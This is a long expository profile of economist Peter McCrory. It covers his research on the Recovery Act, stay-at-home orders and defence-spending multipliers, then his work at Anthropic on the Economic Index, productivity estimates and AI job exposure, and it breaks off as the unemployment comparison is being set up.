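# Peter McCrory's career as an economist and his work at Anthropic

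## Education, early research and jobs before Anthropic

Peter B. McCrory is an economist who leads economic research at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. He trained as an applied macroeconomist, which means he uses data to measure how policies and shocks affect things like employment, output and prices across the economy. Before Anthropic he worked at a regional bank of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), at J.P. Morgan and at LinkedIn, and he co-wrote three published studies of how government policy affected jobs in the two largest US downturns since the Great Depression.

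### The St. Louis Fed and the 2009 stimulus

McCrory earned a BA in economics and philosophy from Covenant College in 2012. From 2013 to 2015 he was a research associate at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. His page on RePEc, an online index of economics papers, lists fourteen reports he co-authored on economic conditions in the areas around St. Louis, Little Rock, Louisville and Memphis, and a January 2014 article with Charles Gascon on Little Rock's uncertain recovery from the recession. He also helped the bank's economists with their research. Dupor and Li (2013) thank him for his help on a paper about the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009, the stimulus law that became the subject of his first published study.

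The Recovery Act cost $840 billion, including about $350 billion in government purchases of goods and services. Economists wanted to know the fiscal multiplier of those purchases, which is the extra output or income produced by each dollar of spending. *Stimulus Spending Had Spillover Effects, Thanks to Commuters* (Dupor, 2015) gives the textbook account. A government purchase raises output directly. The workers it pays then buy more consumer goods, the firms that make those goods pay more in wages, and the cycle repeats. But households may also expect higher taxes and cut their spending now, which could offset some or all of the gain, so theory can't settle the size of the multiplier by itself.

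Bill Dupor and McCrory asked how far those rounds of spending spread geographically. Roughly a third of workers in a typical county work in a different one. Half of Brooklyn's million workers commute to another county, about three-quarters of them to Manhattan. A federal contract in Manhattan should therefore increase spending in Brooklyn's shops. Measuring the contract's effect by comparing Manhattan with Brooklyn would miss that spending and also understate the effect in Manhattan, because Brooklyn had gained too.

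The working paper, which Dupor and McCrory (2014) revised in April 2016, sets out the method in detail. The act obliged recipients of its money to file quarterly reports with ZIP codes, and more than 570,000 businesses, agencies and nonprofits did so. To group counties into local labour markets, the two economists defined an economic distance between any two counties *i* and *j*:

distance = 1 − (commuters from *i* to *j* + commuters from *j* to *i*) ÷ (employed residents of whichever county has fewer)

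A clustering algorithm then merged close counties into 1,293 markets. Dupor and McCrory separated the largest county in each market from the surrounding ones, and related the change in each part's total wages jointly to stimulus spending in that part and in the other.

If Washington sent more money to places in deeper trouble, stimulus would appear to go along with job losses. So the pair read through the act and the agencies' guidance to find programmes whose rules did not favour depressed areas. For example, water grants from the Environmental Protection Agency gave priority to projects ready to start construction within twelve months, and much of the Justice Department's money followed a formula based on population and violent crime. They found nine such programmes, totalling $55.5 billion, and used the spending from these as an instrumental variable, which means they used it to predict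 each area's total and counted only the predicted part in the estimate.

The working paper and published versions of *A Cup Runneth Over* (Dupor and McCrory, 2018) both estimate that, over two years, a dollar of stimulus raised wages by $0.64 where the government spent it and by $0.50 in the neighbouring half of the market. They also estimate that $1 million created 10.3 job-years (one job for one year) where it was spent and 8.5 in the neighbouring half. The working paper puts the cost of a job-year at $53,305, about a third more than typical yearly pay and benefits at the time.

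Some of the evidence for the spillover is quite good. It appears in services, where returning commuters would spend their wages, and hardly at all in goods production. When Dupor and McCrory ran the same comparison county by county, a dollar seemed to add only $0.39 to wages. The figure rose to $1.12 when they merged counties into their 1,293 markets, as one would expect if the county figure left out spillovers. The spillover estimate is still the less certain of the two. With fewer control variables it drops to $0.24, with a standard error of $0.17, so it could be zero. A larger problem, which Dupor and McCrory acknowledge, is that workers and capital move, so part of one region's gain may be another's loss, and they left open how large that part is.

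### Berkeley, and why a local effect need not equal a national one

McCrory moved to the University of California, Berkeley, in 2015 for his doctorate. He worked there as a research assistant to Yuriy Gorodnichenko (2016–2018) and Benjamin Schoefer (summer 2017), and as a teaching assistant in graduate microeconomics and economic history. He returned to the St. Louis Fed twice in 2019 as a visiting scholar. He received his PhD in 2021. Gorodnichenko chaired his committee, which also included Emi Nakamura and David Romer.

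McCrory (2021), in *Essays in Macroeconomics*, his dissertation, starts from a shortage of history. The United States has shut down large parts of its economy for public health or war perhaps three times: in 1918, in the Second World War and in 2020. Nobody can estimate much from three observations. Fifty states that acted at different times and to different degrees offer far more to work with, but they answer a narrower question. McCrory shows why by rewriting the standard regression estimate as an average over pairs of places:

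estimate = weighted average of (*yᵢ* − *yⱼ*) ÷ (*gᵢ* − *gⱼ*)

Here *y* is the outcome in a place, say job losses, and *g* is how much of the policy it received. Pairs of places with a bigger difference in *g* get more weight. The formula uses only differences between places, so any effect the policy has equally on all of them cancels out. The result is a relative, or local, effect. Governments usually want to know the aggregate effect, the one on the whole country, and an economist needs a theory of how places affect each other to work that out from the local effect.

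For the Recovery Act, he studied trade between states instead of commuting. A state that wins a federal contract buys parts and materials from other states, which creates work there. He estimated a local multiplier of 1.46 and a spillover multiplier of 1.33, and argued that their sum, about 2.8, is a rough lower bound on the national multiplier when interest rates are near zero. That figure is high, and it depends on the model that justifies adding the two multipliers.

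The clearest example of the method is *Unemployment Effects of Stay-at-Home Orders* (2020), which he wrote with three Berkeley officemates, ChaeWon Baek, Todd Messer and Preston Mui, in the first months of the pandemic. Almost 17 million Americans filed new claims for unemployment insurance in the three weeks to 4 April 2020, compared with a little over 200,000 a week a year earlier. Over the same three weeks, stay-at-home orders spread from the San Francisco Bay Area to places with 95% of the US population. McCrory and his coauthors asked how many of the claims the orders had caused, given that fear of the virus and a 30% fall in the stock market would have led to job losses anyway.

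Unemployment claims suited the question because states report them every week. A monthly jobs figure would have blurred together the days before and after an order. For the policy dose, the four economists counted how many weeks each county had spent under an order and averaged the counties in a state by employment. Alameda County, in the Bay Area, had been under orders for 13 days by 28 March and Los Angeles for 10. By 4 April the average Californian worker had spent two and a half weeks under an order, the average across states was 1.2 weeks, and five states, among them Iowa and Arkansas, stood at zero. They then ran a regression across the 50 states and the District of Columbia:

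new claims ÷ employment = constant + *β* × weeks of exposure + controls

Each extra week under an order was associated with additional claims estimated at 1.9% of a state's employment, relative to a state without an order.

This relationship is causal only if the timing of the orders was unrelated to other reasons for layoffs. That is a strong assumption, since states with worse outbreaks might well have acted sooner. McCrory and his coauthors added controls for confirmed cases, excess deaths, the generosity of unemployment benefits, the 2016 Trump vote, and each state's mix of industries and share of jobs that people can do from home. The estimate stayed between 1.8% and 2.1%. Because some states' old computer systems had trouble processing the surge in claims, they also checked monthly employment by county and found that a week of exposure lowered it by 1.8%. When they compared only counties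 within the same state, which was possible in twelve states, the effect shrank by about a third, so its direction looks secure but its exact size is less certain.

Multiplying 1.9% by each state's exposure and employment, then adding the results, gives 4 million claims, about 24% of the total. The raw data also suggest that most claims had other causes. In the week ending 28 March, states that were slow to issue orders had barely any exposure, but their median claims were still about 3% of employment, only a percentage point below those of states that acted early. In the simplest regression, the constant is 8%, meaning that a state with no order would have had claims equal to 8% of its employment over three weeks.

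An anonymous referee pointed out that the 8% could be read differently, because the orders in California and New York may also have destroyed jobs in Iowa. The regression can't detect a loss common to all states, which goes into the constant. To see how wrong the 4 million might be, McCrory and his coauthors built a model of two regions that share a currency and trade with each other. They put one region under an order and compared the true national job loss in the model with the figure their own method would have produced.

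| What the order does in the model | Jobs in the other region | True national loss ÷ scaled-up local estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts local demand; prices adjust freely | Fall | 2.21 |
| Cuts local demand for one quarter; prices adjust slowly | Fall | 1.12 |
| Cuts local demand for longer; prices adjust slowly | Rise | 0.43 |
| Cuts local productivity; prices adjust freely | Rise | −0.16 |

When an order cuts demand and prices are free to move, goods from the region under the order become cheaper, buyers switch to them, and the other region loses jobs too. The local comparison then captures less than half of the job losses. When an order cuts production instead, the other region picks up the work and the country loses no jobs in the model, which is why the last number is negative. (In a fifth case, a productivity cut with prices that adjust slowly, employment rises in the region under the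 order, which contradicts the data.) Baek and colleagues used the worst case, in which the true effect was about twice the estimate, as their upper bound. On that assumption, the orders accounted for at most 8 million claims, or roughly half of the total.

That ceiling holds only inside the model. An order in California may also have frightened consumers in states without one by signaling that the virus was serious. McCrory and his coauthors acknowledge that neither their model nor their regression covers this channel, and that it would push the true number up. Using better layoff data, Kudlyak and Wolcott (2024) confirm in *Pandemic Layoffs and the Role of Stay-At-Home Orders* that the early orders quickly led to job losses. They find that local orders from the week of 16 March set off mass layoffs equal to half a percent of the population within one week. They count only mass layoffs, not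 all claims, so their number does not test the 1.9% directly.

### J.P. Morgan and stimulus under lockdown

McCrory worked in J.P. Morgan's economic research group from 2021 to 2022 as a US economist with the rank of vice president. According to his website, he published regular research on US economic conditions, briefed the bank's sales and trading desks every week, and answered clients' requests for commentary in real time.

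His third study appeared while he was there. It combines the subjects of the other two, government spending and stay-at-home orders, and reuses the county data on orders that he and his officemates had put together. *Fiscal multipliers in the COVID19 recession* (Auerbach, Gorodnichenko, Daniel Murphy and colleagues, 2022) examines whether public spending still creates jobs when the law keeps people at home. In a deep recession, idle workers and firms with spare capacity can easily take on new work, which should make the multiplier large. But under lockdown, a contractor may be unable to hire, and workers who do get paid have few places to spend the money, which could make the multiplier smaller.

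They used Department of Defense contracts because military spending responds little to the business cycle and held steady through the spring of 2020, and because the department had exempted its contractors from the orders. They compared about 940 urban areas in April 2020 with the same places a year earlier. The no-lockdown group consisted of the 116 areas that had spent less than three-quarters of a week under orders by 11 April. In that group, $1 million of defence spending supported 22.4 job-years (standard error 5.5), or one job for one month for about every $4,000. In the locked-down areas the estimate was −1.2, which is indistinguishable from zero. The two groups had shown no such difference before the pandemic. They found no rise in consumer spending in either group, so they attribute the extra jobs to idle capacity rather than higher household spending. Their estimate comes to about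 $50,000 per job-year. For comparison, they cite a range of $67,000 to $100,000 from the published Recovery Act study, well above the figure in that study's 2016 working version.

Two pairs of cities illustrate the result. Omaha and Des Moines were not under orders. Omaha had nearly ten times as much defence work relative to its payroll and lost 5.7% of its jobs, compared with 8.9% in Des Moines. Dallas–Fort Worth and Houston both spent almost three weeks under orders. Dallas has a far larger defence industry than any of the other three, yet it lost 16.7% of its jobs, compared with 18.6% in Houston.

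Chodorow-Reich (2021), in *Discussion*, a set of conference slides on the paper, liked the case studies and was harder on the statistics. His summary of the approach was "No good instrument, but trust the t-statistic on the interaction." In earlier work some of the same authors had used swings in national defence spending to isolate contracts that were real news to a city. National defence spending hardly grew between 2019 and 2020, so that tool was too weak, and they fell back on an ordinary regression. They argue that this understates the multiplier but can still detect a difference between two groups, and they show it doing so with data from the Great Recession. Chodorow-Reich also noted that only one of the top defence recipients, Burlington on the Iowa–Illinois border, falls in the no-lockdown group, and that the multiplier changes quite a bit as the cutoff moves from half a week to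 a full one. The authors themselves add that they cannot separate the orders from the outbreaks that prompted them. I would be wrong to call any of this fatal

The contrast between the two groups holds up after checks on city size, outliers and matching, but the figure of 22.4 is less reliable than the contrast. The result also does not make a case for more defence contracts in a pandemic. Most relief in 2020 went to households and firms as transfers, and the paper states that it did not evaluate those programmes.

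### LinkedIn

McCrory moved to LinkedIn in 2022. His CV gives his title there as senior software engineer for AI and economics. As technical lead for market design on an applied science team, he used experiments, machine learning and econometrics to work on pricing, forecasting, personalisation and auction design. He later became a staff research economist at the company's Economic Graph Research Institute and led its research on labour, though he gives no date for the change. The institute studies workers and firms using LinkedIn's own data, which outside economists cannot simply download as they can data on unemployment claims.

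Much of this experience carried over to Anthropic. The stay-at-home paper and the J.P. Morgan job had both required him to judge an economy from figures a few days or weeks old, and at LinkedIn he had used one company's private records to study the labour market. At Anthropic he uses records of conversations with Claude, and more often compares occupations than states. The arithmetic from his dissertation still applies, because an estimate based on comparing jobs more and less exposed to AI leaves out any effect that AI has on all jobs equally.

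## Joining Anthropic and leading the Economic Index

McCrory left LinkedIn for Anthropic around mid-2025. On 17 June 2026 he said on Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast that he had "joined just a year ago" (as transcribed by The Transcript Desk in *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*). His exact start date and first title do not appear to be public. He was there by 15 September 2025, when Anthropic published a report that listed him as a lead author. His own website still described him as a LinkedIn economist on 6 November, presumably because he had not updated it. The earliest known use of the title "Head of Economics" is on his slides for a January 2026 talk, McCrory (2026), *Measuring real-world AI usage and assessing its economic implications*.

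On the podcast, Tracy Alloway asked him why a company trying to make money has an economics research group. McCrory said he was drawn to Anthropic because it cared about how AI might change jobs, productivity and growth, as well as about advancing the technology, and because it was willing to publish evidence useful to others. He wanted to help build the research programme and give "tentative answers to the most pressing questions." This is the account he gave publicly, a year after joining, with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as the other guest.

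### The Index before McCrory

Anthropic had launched the programme's main project, the Anthropic Economic Index, on 10 February 2025, before McCrory arrived. The Index is a series of reports and datasets on which work tasks people use Claude for. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) noted that only AI providers can see directly what people do with their tools. Economists had to rely on forecasts of which tasks AI could do, surveys of users, and experiments on single activities such as writing or coding, none of which could track actual use across the whole economy as the models improved.

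*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin et al., 2025), the first Index report, describes who did what. Alex Tamkin proposed the idea and led the design of the methods. Kunal Handa led the experiments and their implementation. Miles McCain built the technical infrastructure and worked with Handa on the system that matches conversations to tasks. According to his homepage, Tamkin's Stanford PhD was in machine learning, not economics.

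Tamkin and McCain had also led the work on Clio, the system that makes the Index possible. Clio uses Claude to read and sort millions of conversations and gives researchers only the grouped results, so no employee has to read the conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compares the system to Google Trends, which shows what large numbers of people search for without revealing any one person's searches.

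### How a conversation becomes a statistic

For the main analysis in the first report, Handa and colleagues used one million conversations from free and paid personal accounts on Claude.ai between 16 and 23 December 2024. They excluded business customers. A small Claude model screened each conversation to determine whether it might involve an occupational task.

The researchers then matched each remaining conversation to a task in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database that describes each occupation as a list of tasks. O*NET has almost 20,000 tasks, too many to give the model at once, so the researchers had Claude sort them into a tree with 12 broad groups at the top, 474 narrower groups in the middle and the original tasks at the bottom. For each conversation, Claude picked the best group at the top, then the best one beneath it, and finally a single task. To protect privacy, Clio dropped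 any task with fewer than 15 conversations or five user accounts.

In one of the report's illustrative examples, a user pastes in a Python script for data analysis that produces an error, asks Claude to fix it, and then reports a different error. The conversation passes the screening. Claude would then choose the technology branch of the tree, then a group within it, such as programming and debugging computer systems, and at the bottom an O*NET task, such as modifying existing software to correct errors. The task's count goes up by one. If several occupations share the task, each gets an equal fraction of the count.

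Claude separately labels how the user worked with it, choosing from five patterns. Handa and colleagues group these into automation, where the user hands the task over, and augmentation, where the user and Claude work through it together. The Python conversation is a feedback loop because the user mostly passes error messages back to Claude.

| Pattern | Counts as | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Format this documentation |
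| Feedback loop | Automation | Fix this script; now it gives another error |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Draft a marketing strategy; now add some metrics |
| Learning | Augmentation | Explain how neural networks work |
| Validation | Augmentation | Check the logic of this database query |

In the first report, 57% of conversations were augmentation and 43% were automation, but the two categories are harder to separate than one might assume from these figures. Asking for metrics in a draft strategy counts as augmentation. Yet in the June 2026 Index report, Anthropic (2026) gives "edit this email", followed by a request to make it more casual, as an example of a feedback loop, which counts as automation. Someone who takes Claude's first answer and spends an hour rewriting it elsewhere also counts as automating, because Clio analyzes only the chat.

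The sorting is fairly accurate. When the researchers checked 150 conversations by hand, they found the chosen O*NET task acceptable in 86% of cases. In a similar check of the five patterns, they agreed with the label in 90.7%. They used conversations that users had sent feedback on, and these conversations may not be typical.

Computer and mathematical tasks made up 37.2% of conversations. In his slides, McCrory puts software engineering at about 40% of what he calls the "Claude economy", compared with about 3% of the US economy. About 36% of occupations had some Claude use in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only 4% had it in three-quarters or more. People used Claude for a quarter of physical therapists' tasks, including research and patient education but not hands-on treatment. A task counted as having some use if it appeared in as few as fifteen conversations in a million, so these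 percentages measure how widely use has spread, not how much of anyone's work Claude does.

The data have two larger limits, which also apply to every later report. They cover only one company's users, who may differ from people who use other chatbots or none. They also measure usage rather than economic outcomes. A question about diet counts toward the tasks of dietitians even when it comes from someone planning their own meals, and about 23% of the conversations that passed the screening were not for work. Clio can't show whether the user acted on the answer, saved any time, or hired fewer people as a result. Anthropic similarly warns people who explore the data through Claude that the Index reflects patterns in Claude usage, not the labour market as a whole.

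### September 2025: places and firms

A second report, with data from February and March 2025, also came out before McCrory joined. The third, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), was the first with his name on it. It lists Ruth Appel, McCrory and Tamkin as equal lead authors and McCain, Tyler Neylon and Michael Stern as coauthors, but does not specify who wrote which part. The report added geography and business use to the Index. McCrory had also compared US states in both his dissertation and the stay-at-home study.

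To compare places of different sizes, they defined a usage index:

usage index = a place's share of Claude use ÷ its share of the working-age population

A score of 1 means that Claude use in a place matches what its population would predict. Using one million Claude.ai conversations, the team calculated scores of 7 for Israel, 4.57 for Singapore and 0.27 for India. The United States had the largest share of total use, at 21.6%. Within the country, Washington DC (3.82) and Utah (3.78) scored well above California. Scores rise strongly with a country's income. A low score might mean that people use little AI or that they prefer another company's chatbot, and the data don't show which.

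To study business use, the team looked at requests to Anthropic's API, which lets a firm's software call Claude without anyone typing into a chat window. About 77% of this use was automation, compared with about half on Claude.ai. Part of the gap exists because when a program sends the request, no person is there to go back and forth with Claude. The team also found that firms use Claude most for tasks that cost more to run, so price seems to matter less to them than whether Claude can do the job. They argued that for complex tasks, a firm may first have to gather information that is scattered across its systems or known only to its employees.

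On Claude.ai, the share of directive conversations rose from 27% to 39% in eight months, and automation overtook augmentation for the first time. Appel and colleagues could not determine whether this was because better models were completing more tasks alone or because users were learning how to delegate. The first explanation would mean that people who do those tasks for a living are at greater risk of losing their jobs, while under the second, the workers who adapt best may earn more as others fall behind.

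Some of the rise in automation came from the team's switch to a newer Claude model for labelling conversations. Automation was 49% with the newer model and 45% when the team reran the same data with the older one. Directive use still rose significantly, so the direction of the change is credible. But automation led augmentation by only about two percentage points, less than the difference between the two models' figures.

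### January and March 2026: new measures and a shorter lead

The fourth report, *The Anthropic Economic Index report: Economic Primitives*, was published on 15 January 2026. It lists Appel, Maxim Massenkoff and McCrory as equal lead authors. McCain, Neylon and Tamkin contributed again, along with Ryan Heller. In the report's data, from November 2025, augmentation was ahead of automation again, at 52% to 45%. Anthropic (2026) suggested that new features, such as memory and file creation, may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. It still saw an underlying trend towards automation, which the August figures had exaggerated.

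The "primitives" of the title are five simple measures that the team gets by asking Claude standard questions about each anonymised conversation:

- the skills of the user and of Claude
- how complex the task is
- how much freedom the user gives Claude
- whether Claude succeeded
- whether the purpose was work, study or personal

The new measures fill a gap in the first reports, which counted a failed attempt at a task the same as a successful one. Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. The team also used the measures to revise its productivity estimates. The obvious weakness is that Claude is judging its own work. The team compared the measures with outside benchmarks and described them only as directionally accurate.

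The report also includes a thought experiment in which the tasks people already bring to Claude disappear from each job. Travel agents' work would become less skilled, because they would lose complicated planning and keep ticket sales and payments. Property managers would lose bookkeeping but keep contract negotiations, which would make their work more skilled. Jobs may not actually change this way, since a worker with help from Claude might keep the task and do more of it.

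The part closest to McCrory's earlier research asks how fast US states are becoming alike in their use of Claude. The team compared each state's usage index in November with its index in August:

ln(index in November) = *α* + *β* × ln(index in August)

If *β* is 1, the gaps between states stay the same, and the lower it is, the faster they close. The estimate was about 0.77. At that pace, a state with twice the expected use would have about 1.7 times the expected use after three months, and the gap, measured in logarithms, would halve in about eight months. For comparison, the team used a *β* of 0.99 to represent important twentieth-century technologies, at which the gap would take about 17 years to halve. They concluded that use per person could become equal across the states in two to five years.

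They warned that the estimate rested on a single three-month change. Chance could also create the appearance of catching up, because a state that scores low in August partly by chance will tend to score higher in November even if nothing underlying has changed. The team revised the estimate to five to nine years using data from February 2026. They found no catching up between countries, and the gaps had widened slightly by February.

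That revision appeared in the fifth report, *Learning curves*, on 24 March 2026. In its notes to the Index dataset, Anthropic credits the report to Massenkoff, Eva Lyubich, McCrory, Appel and Heller, in that order. They drew samples of one million conversations from Claude.ai and the API between 5 and 12 February. Uses of Claude.ai had become more varied, as the last column here shows.

| Data collected | Augmentation on Claude.ai | Share of the ten most common tasks |
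|---|---|---|
| December 2024–January 2025 | 56% | 21% |
| August 2025 | about 47% | 23% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 24% |
| February 2026 | slightly higher | 19% |

The 56% is from the January 2026 report and differs by a point from the figure in the first report. The drop to 19% came partly from programmers moving from the chat window to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reaches Claude through the API, and partly from new users with everyday questions. Personal use grew from 35% to 42% of conversations, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday.

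The main new finding in Anthropic (2026) was that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had about a 10% higher success rate than newer users, a difference of about five percentage points. The difference shrank to three points when the team compared the two groups on the same narrow task, and was about four after they also took account of country, model and type of use. Easier tasks therefore do not fully explain it. Users may have improved with practice, but early users may also have been unusually capable to begin with. People who signed up a year ago and got nothing out of Claude have probably left, so they are missing from the data. Following the same people over time would be a better test of whether practice helps.

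### June 2026: continuous data and a survey

By mid-2026, a week of chat transcripts no longer showed well how people used Claude. More of the work was going through agents such as Claude Code and Cowork, which can work for a long time after a single instruction. For the June report, the team McCrory headed began sampling conversations every day and could now track use by the hour. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. These patterns are not surprising, which is some reassurance that the classifications pick up real activity.

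The team also started to record what each conversation produced. Explanations were the most common result in chat and Cowork, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15%. The new records helped show how much the choice of product affects the way people delegate. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, compared with one user prompt in Claude Code. A change in the overall share of automation may therefore reflect people moving between Anthropic's products as well as any change in what the models can do. Anthropic updated the Index's public dashboard on 26 June and had not updated it again by mid-November.

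On 22 April 2026 the team launched the Anthropic Economic Index Survey to ask people what they think is happening to their jobs, which usage records can't show. Anthropic (2026) explained that employment and wage statistics often arrive late and that a monthly survey might detect changes sooner. McCrory had used weekly unemployment claims in 2020 for much the same reason. Each month Anthropic invites a small random group of people whose personal accounts are at least two weeks old. An AI interviewer asks about their work, changes in hiring and roles, what they expect over the next year, and what they hope the economy will look like in ten years.

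The first results, in the June report, link the answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their Claude sessions. Nearly six in ten expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work within a year, and more than a third expected it to be able to do most or nearly all of it. Ten per cent thought they were likely to lose their own job within the year. Respondents worried more about junior colleagues, and over a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing their job above 60%.

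These people are far from representative of workers. About 30% had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% were women. The team also excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions during the study period, which removed the people with the least use for Claude. Within this group, those who delegated the most work to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job. Anthropic acknowledges that enthusiasm for AI could explain both their delegation and their optimism. The result hardly changed when the team controlled for how long each person had used Claude, but that is a weak measure of enthusiasm because a new user can be as keen as an early one.

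## Estimates of AI's effect on productivity and jobs

The Index shows which tasks people use Claude for, but not how much they gain from using it or whether anyone loses a job because of it. McCrory and colleagues studied both questions between late 2025 and mid-2026. This work is the main basis for his public position that AI should raise productivity substantially but has so far had little effect on employment.

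### From minutes saved to national productivity

In November 2025 Alex Tamkin and McCrory published *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*. For each of 100,000 Claude.ai conversations, they had Claude estimate how long a competent professional would need to do the work without AI and how long the user had spent doing it with Claude. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 1.4 hours and cost $55 in wages without AI, and Claude cut the time by about 80%. The saving was about 95% for compiling information from reports but only 20% for checking diagnostic images, which specialists already do quickly.

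To turn these savings into a national figure, Tamkin and McCrory used Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting. It holds that small efficiency gains in parts of an economy add up to a total gain, with each part weighted by its share of the economy. In their version the parts are O*NET tasks:

gain in labour productivity = sum over all tasks of (task's share of US wages) × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI)

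A task's share of wages is its occupation's share of the national wage bill multiplied by the fraction of their working time that people in the occupation spend on the task. Claude estimated those fractions too. Tasks that did not appear in the sample count as zero gain.

Suppose programmers earn 5% of all US wages and spend 20% of their time writing code, so that writing code accounts for 1% of wages. If an hour of that work now takes 12 minutes, the time ratio is 5, and ln 5 is 1.61. The contribution to national labour productivity is 0.01 × 1.61, or about 1.6%. That is 0.16 percentage points a year over ten years.

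Adding up the real tasks in the same way gave an increase in US labour productivity growth of 1.8 percentage points a year for a decade. Labour productivity has grown by 1.8% a year since 2019, so the gain would double the recent rate. If every task had an 80% saving, tasks worth only about 11% of US wages would produce this gain. Software developers account for 19% of it. Tamkin and McCrory also multiplied the 1.8 points by labour's 60% share of income to estimate a rise of 1.1 points a year in the growth of total factor productivity, which measures output relative to labour and capital together.

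The calculation assumes that the whole US economy adopts AI within ten years, which could make the estimate too high, and that the models never improve, which could make it too low. Tamkin and McCrory therefore call it an exercise based on current use, not a prediction.

The time estimates are a weaker point. Tamkin and McCrory tested Claude on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the real times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. That is respectable, given that Claude was given only a title and a short description of each task. But the test covered only estimates of how long people take without AI. Tamkin and McCrory had no record of how long users spent on tasks with Claude, and the estimated 80% time saving depends equally on that.

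Claude's instructions were to allow for time spent reviewing answers and doing some work outside the chat, but it had to guess how long these took. Randomised trials cited in the paper mostly found smaller savings, of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and some found that AI made people slower. Some of those trials used older models. Users also presumably bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, so the savings may not carry over to the rest of an occupation's work. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) applies the ratio to transcripts from individual programmers.

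### Failed answers and bottlenecks

The original estimate treated every answer as usable. In the January 2026 Index report, Appel and colleagues multiplied each task's gain by the share of attempts that Claude judged successful. In the programming example, a success rate of two-thirds would reduce the contribution from 1.6% to about 1.1%. The national figure fell from 1.8 points to 1.2 using data from Claude.ai, and to 1.0 using data from the API. In the API data, success rates dropped from around 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% on tasks that would take five hours or more.

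Even the adjusted estimate may be too high, because it counts a failed attempt as saving no time. A worker who tries Claude, checks the answer, rejects it and starts again has lost time.

The report also dealt with a second objection, about bottlenecks. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, and a fivefold speed-up is not small. For changes that large, the formula above works only if extra output from one task can make up fairly easily for a lack of output from others. Five times as much code is worth much less if testing and meetings take as long as before. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution. A value of 1 gives the original formula, and a lower value means that the slow tasks hold back the rest. At 0.5, the programmers' overall speed-up in the example becomes

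1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 ÷ 5) = 1.19

and their contribution to national productivity falls from 1.6% to 0.9%. Appel and colleagues found a similar drop in the national figure.

| Assumptions | Claude.ai, points a year | API, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Allowing for failed tasks | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Bottlenecks (elasticity 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Bottlenecks and failed tasks | 0.8 | 0.6 |
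| Tasks easy to substitute (elasticity 1.5) | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The 1.8 in the first row is weak confirmation of the earlier result, because the team chose a cutoff that reproduced it. The January sample was ten times larger and contained many more rare tasks, so the team had to decide which to include. They kept tasks with at least 200 conversations per million. If they had kept every task with at least 15 conversations, the estimate would have been roughly 5 points. The choice of cutoff therefore matters more than either adjustment, and the data provide no basis for deciding which cutoff is right.

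McCrory continued to cite the higher estimate of 1.8 points in public, on *Odd Lots* in June 2026 and at a Harvard forum on 23 September. According to 赵's *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, a Chinese-language account of the forum, the moderator Jason Furman, Barack Obama's former chief economist, responded that the parts of the economy that AI can't yet automate may limit the total gain. McCrory's own team had found that such bottlenecks could halve the estimate.

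Official statistics don't yet show which figure is closer. In his July 2026 essay, McCrory put labour productivity growth at 2.0% a year from early 2022 to early 2026, compared with 1.6% before the pandemic, according to the summary in Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026). Growth was faster in sectors that use more AI. But he told *Odd Lots* that total factor productivity was "sending the opposite signal", according to The Transcript Desk. He described the evidence for an effect as only suggestive.

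### Exposure and unemployment

Maxim Massenkoff and McCrory studied AI's effect on jobs in *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, March 2026). They distinguish what AI could do in an occupation from what people already use it for. They measure theoretical exposure, meaning what AI could do, with 2023 ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise.

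Observed exposure counts tasks that AI could in theory do and that have enough work-related use of Claude. Automated use gets full weight, and augmentation, where people do the task together with Claude, gets half. Massenkoff and McCrory then average across each job's tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on them. A job with 40% of its hours in automated tasks, 20% in augmented tasks and the rest in neither would score 40% plus half of 20%, or 50%.

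In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure was 94% and observed exposure 33%. McCrory told Fortune that he was "somewhat surprised" by the gap and put the observed figure at "closer to 30%" (Edwards 2026, *Anthropic economics chief talks about the jobs that could be killed*). Edwards describes the theoretical figure as the share of work that AI could replace, but the ratings are about speed, and a programmer who works twice as fast with AI has not been replaced.

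Only part of the gap is untapped potential. If programmers used Claude for every task but always collaborated with it, their observed exposure would be only 50%. Work they do with other companies' models doesn't count. Some tasks are also slow to change for legal or practical reasons. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully feasible for AI, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen anyone use Claude for it.

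Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry workers scored 67%, even though Claude covers only two of their nine tasks, because one of the two takes up most of their day. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, had no observed exposure. The most exposed quarter of workers earned 47% more than those with no exposure and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree.

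To look for job losses, Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment in the two groups using the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate:

effect = (change in unemployment among the most exposed) − (change among the unexposed)

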